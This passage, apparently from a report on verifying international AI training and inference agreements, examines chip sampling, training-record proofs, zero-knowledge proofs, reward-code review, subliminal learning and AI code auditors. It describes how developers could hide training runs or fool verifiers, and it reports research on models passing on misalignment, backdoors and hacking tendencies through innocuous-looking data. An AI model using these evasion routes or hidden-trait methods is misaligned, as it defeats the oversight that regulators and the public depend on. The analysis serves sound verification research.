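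Adding a model to the approved set is also slower when the model is part of the hardware. *Exstill* (2026), a study of a competing design, reports that Taalas expects to take about two months to produce a chip for a new model. The delay matters most for repairs. If someone discovers that an approved model gives dangerous answers to an unusual kind of question, its operators can switch the chips off, add an adapter or wait for new chips. If the chips loaded their weights from memory, the operators could install a corrected model as soon as it was approved. *Exstill* also warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

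### What approvers have to decide

Under all of these designs, somebody must still judge whether a model is safe before it goes on the list or into a chip. The verifier then enforces that judgement. Barnett shows that simpler agreements also rely on such a judgement. They permit inference on existing models because their drafters consider those models not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, states would have to look for forbidden work among its outputs or allow only approved models.

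Approvers can examine a model for weeks, with its weights and training data in front of them, while a verifier watching a power meter has to decide from a signal that carries almost no information about danger. But an approver's mistake lasts longer. The "educational" version of GPT-4.1, for example, misbehaved mainly when the questions resembled its training data. An approver who asked only the standard questions would probably have passed it, and every correct check afterwards would have confirmed that the chips were running an approved model.

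Better monitoring can't reduce this kind of error. Suppose developers submit 50 models for approval, five of them are dangerous, and the tests catch four. The fifth goes on the approved list, and a verifier with perfect instruments will stop all unlisted models but let that one run anywhere.

A model may also be safe for most uses and dangerous for a few. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers models that can do research the parties have banned, such as work on better training methods. Approving a model's weights doesn't determine what users will ask it to do, so the paper describes running automatic classifiers over all prompts and outputs. Because inference needs relatively few chips, this monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually every relevant cluster.

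Safety research is the hardest to approve because it can require training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two ways to pause a leading company. In the first, all of the company's compute serves customers, leaving none for capability or safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) treats this kind of pause as relatively simple to enforce, but only as a stopgap until training can resume under other rules. In the second, the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that this depends on the compute assigned to safety research really being used for it, which raises the same problem as IFP's hardest rule.

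The AI Futures Project also proposes something between these two. In its example, a company must devote at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. A verifier could check much of the 70% by comparing traffic with an approved list, but somebody has to read the research to decide whether the 25% went to safety.

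## Checking that a run was the one declared

Plan A's audited clusters and the scientific preserves of the hardwired pause would both allow some training. A verifier would have to check that each run there used the code and data its developer had declared. The surest check is to repeat the whole run. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this for every run would need as much compute for audits as all AI developers combined. In most proposals, the developer instead keeps a record of the run and the verifier tests a small random part of it.

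### Sampling the chips

Shavit set out the design that later work builds on. It has four steps:

1. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model, so it saves only that part.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every model, which contains the training data, the hyperparameters and a series of checkpoints.
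3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. For each saved copy of weights, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from.
4. The two sides check together that training according to the transcript would lead to the saved weights.

Saved weights that fit no transcript point to a run that the developer never declared.

Inspectors don't have to read every chip's log. If a share f of the chips took part in a hidden run, a randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, and s such chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)ˢ. The chance of finding at least one chip that took part is therefore

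1 − (1 − f)ˢ.

If 1% of the chips took part and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of chips in the hidden run | 30 chips checked | 300 chips checked | 3,000 chips checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The total number of chips hardly matters. A sample of 300 chips works about as well for a total of a million as for 10,000, as long as the hidden run uses the same share of the total.

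In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chips (1,000) would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, at half utilisation and with 16-bit arithmetic. A run on 100 chips would need 231 days, and a single inspection of 300 chips would have a 26% chance of exposing it. But seven monthly inspections, each of a new random sample, would raise the chance to 88%.

The chance of detection needed depends on what the cheat stands to lose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one researcher's working draft of a design for checks between rival states, uses the condition that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure must exceed the expected gain from cheating. At a 26% chance of detection, the loss must be about four times the expected gain, while at 95% it only has to be slightly larger.

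The formula holds only if every chip in the hidden run is on the inspectors' list and its firmware saved a copy of the weights during the run. If only half of the chips had saved one, checking 300 would give a 78% chance of detecting the run instead of 95%. Shavit proposed tracking chips through the supply chain to keep the list complete. But hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features needed for trustworthy logging.

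### Fixing the record in advance

If a developer could write the transcript after an inspection, it could fit the transcript to whatever the inspectors had found. Hash commitments make this much harder. A hash is a number computed from a file, typically 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If a developer gives a verifier the hash of its training data in January, it can't swap the data undetected in June, because the verifier would compute the hash of the new file and see that it differs.

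For large datasets, a developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing every passage, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until one number, the root, remains. A tree for a billion passages has about 30 levels, so to prove that a passage belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals that passage and about 30 hashes. The verifier uses them to recompute the root, without seeing the other passages.

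A commitment doesn't show that the developer used the file, however. Someone could commit to a harmless dataset and train on another one.

### Testing a transcript against the model

Choi and colleagues tried to close this gap. They use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. It must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject a false one. The transcript the developer hands over contains the data in order of use, the settings needed to repeat the run, and the checkpoints. Each pair of neighbouring checkpoints marks the start and end of a segment.

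The most direct test is to retrain a segment. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = distance between recomputed and recorded weights ÷ average distance that the two versions moved from the start.

If both versions moved 100 units and ended up 3 units apart, the error is 3%. The verifier accepts errors below an agreed tolerance. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can do it for only a few segments.

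A cheaper test, which the verifier can apply to every segment, relies on the fact that models do unusually well on text they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage.

In experiments with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and two models from the open Pythia family, memorisation of a passage was on average highest at the checkpoint directly after the training segment that contained it, and then faded. The pattern was clearer in the Pythia model with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. A developer who faked a checkpoint without training on the listed data would have trouble reproducing this pattern.

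The verifier can use the same test to estimate how much data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorisation rose during the segment for a sample of unseen passages, and finds the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. If the developer trained on the listed passages, far fewer than a tenth of them should fall below that value. If 4% do, the developer probably skipped at most 40% of the segment's data (4% divided by 10%).

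The developer also has to compute the run's random seed from the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If developers could choose these freely, they might be able to construct a false transcript that still leads to the finished model.

Choi and colleagues consider four kinds of false claim:

| What the developer did | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Trained on only part of the listed data | Many of the listed passages show too little memorisation |
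| Trained on extra data that it did not list | Retraining on the listed data leads to different weights |
| Put together checkpoints that did not follow from one another | Memorisation of earlier passages does not fade in the usual way |
| Made up other data that would lead to the same model | The dataset fixes the seed, so the developer can't choose a convenient start or order |

In their experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of these attacks, including every published attack on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method which shows only that someone did the work of training a model. The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. But Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the tests would withstand new attacks, and their verifier sees all of the training data and weights.

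Small departures from the record are hard to catch. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few passages, so they concentrate on differences in a substantial fraction of the data. In the earlier example of two 70-billion-weight models, the virus papers made up 0.1% of the tokens. If all of them fell into one of 1,000 segments, a verifier who used 1% of the run's compute to retrain ten random segments would have a 1% chance of including that one.

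A verifier with its own collection of dangerous papers might do better by measuring how well the checkpoints memorised those papers. For comparison, it would need similar papers that the developer could not have used, because a model may predict such text well without having trained on it.

### Why a repeated run does not match exactly

A check by retraining has to allow for small differences, because two runs of the same program usually end with slightly different weights. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a chip that keeps four digits might add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

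AI chips split long sums among thousands of small calculating units. The order in which the units finish can vary between runs, which can change the last digits of the result. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so these differences can build up.

Hash commitments can't show whether two sets of weights are nearly the same, because a difference in the last digit of a single weight produces an entirely different hash. The verifier has to compare the weights themselves and decide how much difference to allow. With a wider tolerance, it flags fewer honest developers but misses more small lies.

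The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. The overhead is much higher when several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer, as they often do in large runs. For big messages, existing software that guarantees a fixed order reduces the bandwidth between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software for this case.

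Inference has the same problem, since one changed word affects everything the model writes after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues avoid this by comparing each generated token with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model. The whole reply doesn't have to match, so harmless noise need not count as cheating.

### Records from the network cables

Shavit's design relies on firmware that both sides trust, and rival states may not be able to agree on such firmware. The design in *A system overview* instead collects evidence from the cables between machines, so the parties could add the monitoring equipment to chips already in use.

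As in Plan A, the verifier has a random sample of the traffic recomputed. But here the taps give the verifier only signed hashes, and the prover stores the traffic. The verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover must load the matching traffic into sealed computers on the site, which report a result in an agreed form.

The verifier can't tell from a hash what the traffic contained, so the prover can also supply a list that describes each stretch of traffic, for instance as the reply to a particular request. The verifier doesn't have to trust this list, because a prover that mislabels a stretch risks exposure whenever the verifier picks that stretch to check.

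The sampling formula applies here too, with f as the share of records that differ from the declaration. The draft's author expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. With a million checks a day, hidden work that appeared in three in every million records would have a 95% chance of being detected within a day, if each check reliably recognised it.

With so many checks, equipment faults will also cause some mismatches. If faulty equipment spoiled one record in a million, the verifier would see about one false mismatch a day. The author warns that a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. The draft therefore calls for tests before deployment to learn which faults are typical. The parties would also agree on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure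 than the last, ending in a finding of technical error or malice.

Separate devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes and compare them, so neither state would have to trust the other's chips. The draft's target is for the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

Taps between machines record little of a run that fits inside one machine. The 25-minute fine-tuning run described earlier needs only one chip, so its gradients would never cross a monitored cable. A verifier could still notice data entering the machine or new weights leaving it. The draft also includes memory wiping and an account of how the chips' time was used.

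### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Developers might also use zero-knowledge proofs to show, for instance, that a particular training step used the committed data and code. The verifier would not need the weights or a sealed computer to run them on.

Until recently, researchers considered such proofs hopeless for large models. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that the proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The best existing system for fine-tuning, VeriLoRA, takes around 250 seconds to prove one update of a low-rank adapter on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a run of 43 updates would take three hours, and proving a million updates would take about eight years.

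Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost would fall enormously if developers proved only randomly chosen parts of a run. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the network's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the chips also hash some of the intermediate results from each layer. A tap or a secured network card hashes the messages between servers.
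3. The auditor freezes this chain of hashes with a signature and only then reveals which steps it will challenge.
4. For each challenged step, the developer loads the saved weights and repeats the calculation. It then proves that the values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct.

The tap is there to stop a developer from inventing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. The proof also covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas most earlier systems first converted the model to whole numbers.

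Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost would come from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. These figures are projections for a system that nobody has built, and they list 13 open problems in the proposal.

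Storage is one practical difficulty. A copy of the weights for a model of this size takes about 810 gigabytes, so the developer would keep only the last 100 or so steps, which would take 81 terabytes. If each step took five seconds, 100 steps would cover just over eight minutes of training. For an auditor to challenge an older step, the developer would have to either keep far more data or replay the run exactly from an earlier checkpoint.

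The protocol also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with the simplest case because every later stage builds on pre-training. But reinforcement learning and mixtures of experts are increasingly important to leading models, so a working first version might not be able to verify the runs that an agreement was mainly meant to cover.

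### FlashProve and proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs are much more advanced for inference than for training. On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. A customer or regulator can check the proof without seeing the weights.

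Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can produce proofs for about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. The fingerprint takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

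Producing FlashProve's proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

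Sampling would again reduce the computing needed. If proving a reply takes 80 times as much computing as generating it, proving one reply in 10,000 adds 0.8%. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the verifier had picked.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". They would suit a list of approved models, because a provider could use them to show that its answers came from a model on the list. But FlashProve covers neither the backward pass nor the weight update, so it can't prove anything about a training run. It also doesn't account for a data centre's other computation, so the operator could supply a valid proof for every reply while training an undeclared model on other chips.

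FlashProve's proofs don't cover the version of a model that companies normally run, either. Like most such systems, it works with whole numbers, so Anthropic had to make an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated by the ordinary version matched the integer version's preferred token at every position.

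*Sable* (Solberg 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the two versions of the model differed in their most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, even the lower rate would mean that a 100-token reply matched in full less than once in a thousand (0.932¹⁰⁰). An honest provider that served the ordinary model would therefore fail an exact check on nearly every long reply.

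Solberg responds that providers should serve the integer version. His system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including the random choices among likely words, which FlashProve doesn't check. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it. The conversion to integers also loses some accuracy. Sable's version of one 32-billion-weight model had the same top-ranked token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The proofs leak information about the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

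*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes leaving the served model unchanged and proving that randomly chosen blocks of its calculation were correct to within rounding error. The sampling formula applies again, with f as the share of the calculation that is wrong. With the default settings, the proof needs 315 samples but is only guaranteed to catch a provider who gets at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens wrong. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples. The default settings might catch a company that quietly swaps in a cheaper model, but a treaty verifier would probably want stricter ones.

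Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, but that proof doesn't cover the faster C++ program the team wrote for everyday checking. The Lean and C++ versions agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### True records of dangerous runs

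Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the insecure code from Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments and declares the run truthfully. The developer commits to the 5,400 examples and records all 43 updates. The chip logs fit the transcript, and on machines that add in a fixed order, the verifier reproduces the final weights exactly. The verifier should certify this record as accurate. It would also certify a truthful record of the run on secure code, which produced a better-behaved model.

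A retraining test with a tolerance of 3% and a zero-knowledge proof with a negligible chance of error both check whether the chips did what the developer declared. Here they did in both runs, so greater precision wouldn't help tell the two apart. A truthful record is as likely to match for a dangerous run as for a safe one, so even a perfect match doesn't change the probability that a run is dangerous. A match does give the verifier good reason to believe that it has the right data to read and the right model to test, which it wouldn't have if the record were false.

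## Reading the training code and data

Once a verifier has confirmed a developer's record, it has the code and data that produced the model and can read them for signs of an unsafe method. Unlike a power reading, these files contain much of what makes a run dangerous, but they are hard to judge. Part of the job is detecting code and data designed to fool a recomputation check, which Baker and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

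### One number in the reward

The code that trains a language model is mostly generic and runs the same steps on poems as on papers about viruses. What the model learns depends mostly on the data, the settings and, in reinforcement learning, the reward function, the code that scores the model's outputs.

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and to warn users about weaknesses in them. In outline, the code might look like this:

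```
repeat 1000 times:
    questions = next_batch(dataset)
    answers   = model.generate(questions)
    rewards   = tests_passed(answers) + w × gives_warning(answers)
    update(model, answers, rewards)
```

Here tests_passed is the share of tests that the program passes, and gives_warning is 1 if the answer warns the user about a weakness and 0 if it doesn't. The number w comes from a settings file and determines how much a warning is worth. Say the model writes two answers to the same question. One passes 80% of the tests and includes a warning, while the other passes all of them but has no warning.

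| | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Answer without a warning | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The update makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. With w at 0.5 the model learns to warn users, and with w at 0.1 it learns not to. The two versions of the code have the same number of lines and do the same arithmetic for each answer, so they take the same time, at least until the answers start to differ in length. A reviewer who reads "w = 0.1" has no obvious reason for suspicion. The result flips at w = 0.2, but to work that out a reviewer would need to know how many test points an answer usually loses by including a warning, which isn't in the code.

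The grader is also hard to assess from the training code. A few lines can't recognise an honest warning, so the company would probably use a second neural network for gives_warning. The training code would then contain only a call to that network, whose standards lie in its weights. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes model weights as "completely intractable to reason about". Very different systems can also differ by only a little code. In his example, adding a simple loop turns an AI tool that only suggests actions into an agent that carries them out.

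Developers miss faults in their own training code even when they want to find them. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes "silent bugs", which cause wrong outputs or gradients without a crash or an error message, and concludes that no universal test can reliably catch them all. A tool called *torchtest2* (2026) runs 18 automatic checks on a neural network. It caught far more of the deliberately inserted bugs than earlier checks did, but most of the bugs in two collections of real silent bugs lay outside the network, where its checks don't reach. Verifiers have a harder task than developers because they depend on the developer to tell them what the program is supposed to do, and the developer may have a reason to mislead them.

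### Rice's theorem

Some critics go further and say that checking code for safety is mathematically impossible. They cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 and which also came up in the debate over Plan A. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what output a program gives for each input, and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

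To prove this, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "prints a forbidden recipe". For any program A, one could write a new program that runs A without showing its output, then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe only if A eventually stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

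Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A verifier, like Plan A's approvers, can refuse whatever it doesn't understand. It might accept only programs that consist of an approved training loop with a fixed number of steps and settings within stated ranges. The theorem doesn't rule out such a verifier, though it would reject many harmless programs. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it matches an approved file or contains a particular line.

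The proof of Rice's theorem also depends on programs that might run forever. A training run of 1,000 steps always ends, so anyone with enough chips can find out what it produces by running it. The verifier would still have to decide whether the resulting weights were safe. The main difficulty is that nobody can write down "safe" as a precise property of a model, and that would be true even if the theorem were false.

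Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a similar point about formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. He isn't opposed to it, but says someone must still show that the specification captures what people care about in the real world. For example, a verifier might prove that the code above computes the declared reward, and the proof would hold equally well for w = 0.5 and w = 0.1. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for current proof tools, and that proofs can be irrelevant to the real program if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

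### Subliminal learning

A verifier might hope to make up for unrevealing code by reading the data. In 2025, however, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no visible trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design, which uses a "teacher" model and a "student" model:

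1. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, each at most three digits long.
3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls.

When the experimenters then asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. These teachers passed on their misalignment through lists of numbers, even after the experimenters had removed numbers with negative associations.

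Ordinary sentences can carry a trait too. Gisler and colleagues asked a dolphin-loving version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to rephrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. They kept only the paraphrases that another AI model rated most faithful to the originals. A student trained on 10,000 of them chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The gain was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. It varied a great deal between animals. It was 11 points for eagles and between two and three for elephants and wolves, and for owls it was too small to rule out chance.

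Most of these experiments concern a model's favourite animal, a trait that a treaty would have no reason to regulate. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested more serious traits and found that a student can also acquire a new ability, a backdoor (a hidden trigger for particular behaviour) and a tendency to hack while working as an agent. It cautions that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

### When a trait passes from one model to another

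Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how fragile subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and varied the adapters' size, or rank. Students picked up the trait most at middling ranks and not at all when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on context. A student trained with one standard opening instruction named wolves in 50% of its answers when the same instruction came before the question, but in only 13% with no instruction. The paper concludes that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

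Five months later, Feng and colleagues traced part of this result to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, although small adapters need a higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly. They then trained students in different ways on the same 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible adapter. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

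A verifier who had the data but not the settings therefore could not have predicted the result. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI-generated data consider how the developer will use it. They hypothesise that restricting the training, for example with a small adapter, favours simple changes to the model, and that a liking for cats may be one such change.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, which is its most useful limit for a verifier. One proposed explanation is that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raises its probability of writing certain numbers. If so, these links may differ between models, and numbers that make one model more likely to write "owl" may have little effect on another. Feng and colleagues found transfer between different base models, but it was weak. Transfer was stronger in a related experiment, "phantom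 transfer", in which the teacher answers ordinary questions. However, the data contained faint traces of the teacher's preference, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading. In experiments so far, the effect has mostly been weak when the data look clean and come from an unrelated model, the case that would worry a verifier most.

A verifier could also try to trace a trait back to the examples that caused it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) scored number lists by comparing the gradient each one produced with the gradient for naming the target animal. In one Qwen model this worked well for dogs. A student trained on only the lowest-scoring lists named dogs less often than it had before any training. The method worked less well for elephants, and in another model most of the scores for whole lists were no better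 than chance. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable. But all these scores require the experimenter to know which trait to look for, so a verifier checking for any harmful trait would first have to guess which one might be present.

Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it may still help. A verifier could demand the name of the model that generated each dataset and be most suspicious of models that share a base with the one in training. A hash commitment wouldn't confirm that name, because it fixes a file's content without showing which model generated it. The verifier would need a record of the generation run, which it could check by recomputation like any other declared work.

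### Methods on a whitelist

A reviewer can't search for the signs of a training method that nobody has described yet. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore relies on an "AI Technique Whitelist". Before approving a run, inspectors would check that its code uses only methods on the list, which would stop new methods that they might let through if they had only a list of forbidden ones. The treaty's technical body would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during the run. Scher and colleagues add that an unlisted method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

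The whitelist is less useful against harmful combinations of familiar methods. Any reasonable whitelist would include small adapters, because they are a standard technique. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, switching from full fine-tuning to an adapter was enough to pass on the preference for cats, and inspectors might well have approved such a switch in advance as a small change.

The draft restricts research as well as training runs. Article VIII covers research into better methods for training general-purpose models, training spread over unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A "Research Controls" division would class each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work if they let the division monitor it. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish Banned work. Research on particular applications,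 such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary to protect the limit on compute. Under their rule, someone must sort methods by effect, which is hardest when a method makes a model both safer and more capable.

Suppose a team builds a program that finds false steps in a model's reasoning. When the team uses it as a grader in training, the model makes fewer false claims, but it also reaches its old score in mathematics with half the compute. The division would have to answer several questions:

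- *Does the team's purpose matter?* Apparently not. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, whatever the reason for doing it. This avoids the need to judge intent, which makes IFP's hardest rule so difficult to verify.
- *Is the saving large enough?* The draft restricts methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, and gives no figure. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, halving the compute is worth about seven and a half months of progress. One such method may seem minor, but five would cut the requirement 32-fold.
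- *Does an exemption apply?* The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, so the team could perhaps use its program to test finished models. As a source of rewards, the same file would be part of a training method.
- *When does the team have to ask?* It learned about the saving from the experiment, after doing the research. For such cases the draft requires a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

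Controlled status seems the natural answer, since it would keep the safety benefit and let the division watch how the method develops. But another panel could reasonably ban the method, and no one could tell from the team's code which panel was right.

The same kind of training technique could make one run safer and another more dangerous, depending on the data. Some researchers have proposed a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during fine-tuning, as a defence against emergent misalignment. But Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties strengthen the transfer of hidden traits in subliminal learning.

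Inspectors also wouldn't see the code for most research, because small experiments stay below 10²² FLOP and need no approval. The research ban still applies to these experiments. Scher and colleagues propose to enforce it mainly by having US and Chinese inspectors interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are commonly thought critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Regularly interviewing hundreds of people seems feasible, but someone outside that group could also have an important idea.

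### How often AI reviewers find faults

Reading all the code for a large run would take a long time. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 670 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work, to read 200,000 lines. The developer's staff may also be unable to explain every line, because AI systems now write much of this code. Feng and colleagues, for example, disclose that they used AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to write code and launch and monitor experiments.

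AI systems can also do the reviewing. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one company checks code written by a model from another. The experiment used 110 faulty Python functions and 150 correct ones. The faulty functions had passed every test the reviewer could see but failed hidden ones. A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight readings together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

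CrossAudit did better on scientific code, where it caught 72.8% of faulty programs and wrongly flagged 36.0% of correct ones. The wording of the task made a large difference. With an earlier description of the same programs, it caught 87.7% of the faulty ones but wrongly flagged 68.7% of the correct ones.

*ReproBridge* (2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates in a test closer to AI development. Two people checked 818 outcomes of tasks based on the code of eight machine-learning papers and judged 39 invalid. OpenAI's Codex found 31 of these and Claude found 24. Each wrongly flagged only four of the 779 valid outcomes.

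The likelihood ratio introduced earlier (here the first percentage in each row divided by the second) makes these results easier to compare.

| What the reviewer checked | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings (Dong) | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Scientific code, eight readings (Dong) | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Machine-learning outcomes, Codex (*ReproBridge*) | 79.5% | 0.5% | 155 |
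| Machine-learning outcomes, Claude (*ReproBridge*) | 61.5% | 0.5% | 120 |

If 1% of submitted programs were faulty, an alarm with a ratio of 1.9 would raise the probability that a flagged program is faulty to only about 2%, while one with a ratio of 155 would raise it to about 61%. Differences in the material probably explain much of the gap between the ratios. Dong's general test left out every faulty function that had failed a visible test, and *ReproBridge*'s auditors judged the outcomes of tasks instead of searching short programs for subtle errors.

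AI reviewers have done very well at finding planted flaws in a simpler setting. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI model that could only query medical prediction models found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The flaws included reversing the effect of a known risk factor, which a reviewer with some medical knowledge can recognise as wrong.

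Training code often has no such standard. Two AI raters judged that 44 of the 57 faulty functions that CrossAudit's first three groups of reviewers never flagged had written descriptions that didn't settle what the function should do. The weight on warnings in the earlier example has the same problem, because no reviewer can call 0.1 a mistake unless someone has written down what the reward is supposed to achieve.

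These tests provide little evidence of how well a verifier would do against a covert adversary. The faults in Dong's code were accidental, and none of the tests had an operator trying to hide an unsafe training method from the reviewer. The detection rates are also only for AI reviewers, so they don't show how well human inspectors would do.

### Making the code easier to judge

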